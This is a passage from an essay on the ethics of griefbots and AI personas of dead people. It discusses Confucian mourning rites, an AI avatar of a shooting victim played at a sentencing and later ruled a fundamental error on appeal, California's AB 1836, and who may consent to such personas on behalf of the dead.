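Imitating the dead is an old practice, and not an obviously unhealthy one. Alexis Elder's *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?* (2020) defends some uses of griefbots by drawing on classical Chinese philosophy. In ancient Chinese sacrifices, a living person called the *shi*, often a grandson of the dead man, sat in his place and accepted food and drink on his behalf. In the third century BCE, the Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote approvingly of such rites. His opponents, the followers of Mozi, considered elaborate funerals and long mourning a waste of labour and goods.

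Xunzi thought that educated people understood the rites for the dead as a human practice that gave grief and gratitude a proper form and set limits to them. He didn't defend the rites by claiming that spirits ate the food. According to a saying attributed to Confucius, it is unfeeling to treat the dead as simply dead and unwise to treat them as alive. The objects buried with the dead reflected this. People strung the musical instruments but left them untuned, so that no one could mistake them for instruments the dead would play.

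On this view, a griefbot need not deceive anyone or be a sign that a mourner is in denial. People can mean what they say to an imitation while knowing that it is one. The argument also does not depend on whether Feinberg or Partridge was right, because the rites express what the living owe the dead and make the living more grateful, whether or not the dead gain anything.

But the rites had features that most griefbots lack. The family chose the *shi*, and everybody present knew whose grandson he was. He played a small part on fixed occasions and then went home. A griefbot answers at any hour, makes new claims about the past and may belong to a company that loses a subscriber if the user stops mourning. Li and Lan's participants valued constant availability, the feature that fits the Confucian model worst. A service used once a year would fit much better, and something close to that exists.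 According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, a Chinese engineer said he had helped more than 600 families achieve a "reunion" with dead relatives for the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival.

Designers could even borrow Xunzi's idea of the untuned instrument by giving a griefbot a visible limit. If it could retell the grandmother's stories but not comment on today's news, it would remind people what it is more gently than a notice would. Some users would find this frustrating, which is roughly the intention in Xunzi's terms.

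### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

A griefbot used at home mostly affects the family, but an AI persona of a dead person can also affect people outside it. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, before the judge decided how long Horcasitas would spend in prison, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of Pelkey spoke to the court and to Horcasitas.

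His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the avatar's words. O'Grady (2026) reports in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* that Wales feared the judge would know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting. The family made the avatar from photographs and a YouTube video. Wales wanted the longest sentence the law allowed, but she says she tried to keep her own anger out of the script. The avatar didn't ask for any particular sentence. Wales also didn't have it forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have done so.

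This was more care than most sponsors take, but it still didn't work as she describes. The avatar said that Pelkey believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* describes its words as forgiving, and the judge seems to have heard them the same way, since he said he "loved that AI" and told the family that he had heard the forgiveness in it. A general statement about Pelkey's faith, delivered with his face to the man who shot him, was taken as forgiveness that nobody had given. Pelkey may well have believed in forgiveness without being ready to forgive the shooting.

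The judge sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had asked for. Nobody can tell how much the avatar contributed, because Wales also read a statement of her own, ten other relatives gave theirs, and dozens of friends wrote letters. The video could have lengthened the sentence despite its message of forgiveness, because it made Pelkey vivid and likeable, as intended.

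In September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals overturned Horcasitas's sentence but left his manslaughter conviction in place. They found that the trial court committed a "fundamental error" by allowing the video and relying on it. He should now get a new sentence.

Although everyone in the courtroom knew that Pelkey was dead and that the video was AI-generated, it was still a problem because it changed the status of what Wales had to say. If a sister tells a judge, "Chris believed in forgiveness", the judge will treat this as her account of her brother, but when his likeness says it in the first person, it seems to be his evidence about himself. The classicist Kathleen Coleman, who spoke alongside Wales at Harvard in October 2026, pointed out that "Nobody is ever completely predictable", however sure a scriptwriter is of what someone would have said.

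Horcasitas also had interests at stake, though he had neither sponsored the avatar nor chosen to talk to it. He couldn't question it. In principle he could dispute what Wales said about her brother, but a defendant who argues with a video of the man he killed is unlikely to make a good impression. As with invented testimony from Holocaust survivors, the best course is to let living witnesses speak as themselves and to play recordings the dead person really made. The YouTube video of Pelkey would have shown the judge how he spoke, unscripted, when he was alive.

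### Who may consent for the dead

Pelkey's family had a good claim to speak about him, but it isn't obvious that this gave them a right to speak *as* him. The law is of limited help. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* notes that the EU's data protection regulation doesn't cover dead people's data. In the United States, the rules vary by state.

California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, requires the rights holders' consent to make or distribute a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in an audiovisual work or sound recording. Anyone who does so without consent owes them $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Protection lasts for 70 years after the death. The law exempts news, satire, scholarship and some documentary and biographical uses.

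A person can choose by contract, trust or will who will hold the right to consent after her death. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his image to a foundation and restricted their use for 25 years. If a person makes no arrangement, the right passes to her family, and people who together own more than half of it can decide for everyone. For example, if a singer leaves a husband and two children, the husband gets half and each child gets a quarter. If he wants a persona and both children object, neither side has more than half, so nobody can license it. If one child agrees with him, the two of them hold three quarters and can license it even if the other child objects.

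AB 1836 treats a dead performer's voice as property and doesn't account for what she would have wanted. Her heirs can license a persona even if they know she hated the idea, unless she made arrangements to prevent it. The law also protects only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death, so Bianca's grandmother Laura would not have qualified. A text-only griefbot isn't covered either, because it doesn't replicate anyone's voice or likeness. Even a famous singer's talking griefbot may not be covered, because a private conversation isn't clearly an audiovisual work or a sound recording. The law would matter more for the AI Darth Vader, which had the Jones family's permission, than for most services mourners use.

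Relatives are still the natural people to ask for permission. When fans in China made an avatar of the dead singer Qiao Renliang, his parents were outraged and said it "exposed scars". A rule requiring their permission would have spared them that. But family permission protects a dead person only as far as the family's aims match that person's. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, made an AI version of him, at first to hear his voice again. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public as part of their campaign for gun control. Oliver's parents probably knew his mind better than anyone, and he may well have agreed with everything the AI version said. But they also had their own cause, and he couldn't correct them if they got something wrong.

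Relatives should decide as the dead person would have, which is the standard doctors recommend for surrogates. They should keep in mind that surrogates who try this with medical treatment are wrong about a third of the time. They should need less evidence of the person's wishes for a private griefbot that quotes their letters than for a public one that gives new opinions. A general remark about wanting to be remembered might be enough for the private griefbot but not for the public one.

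Anyone who cares how their persona is used after their death can make the decisions easier for the people they leave behind. They could keep a page with their will that names who decides, which messages that person may use, who may talk to the persona and which subjects it must avoid. The page could also allow the people who talk to the persona to switch it off, a clause Henry's children needed.
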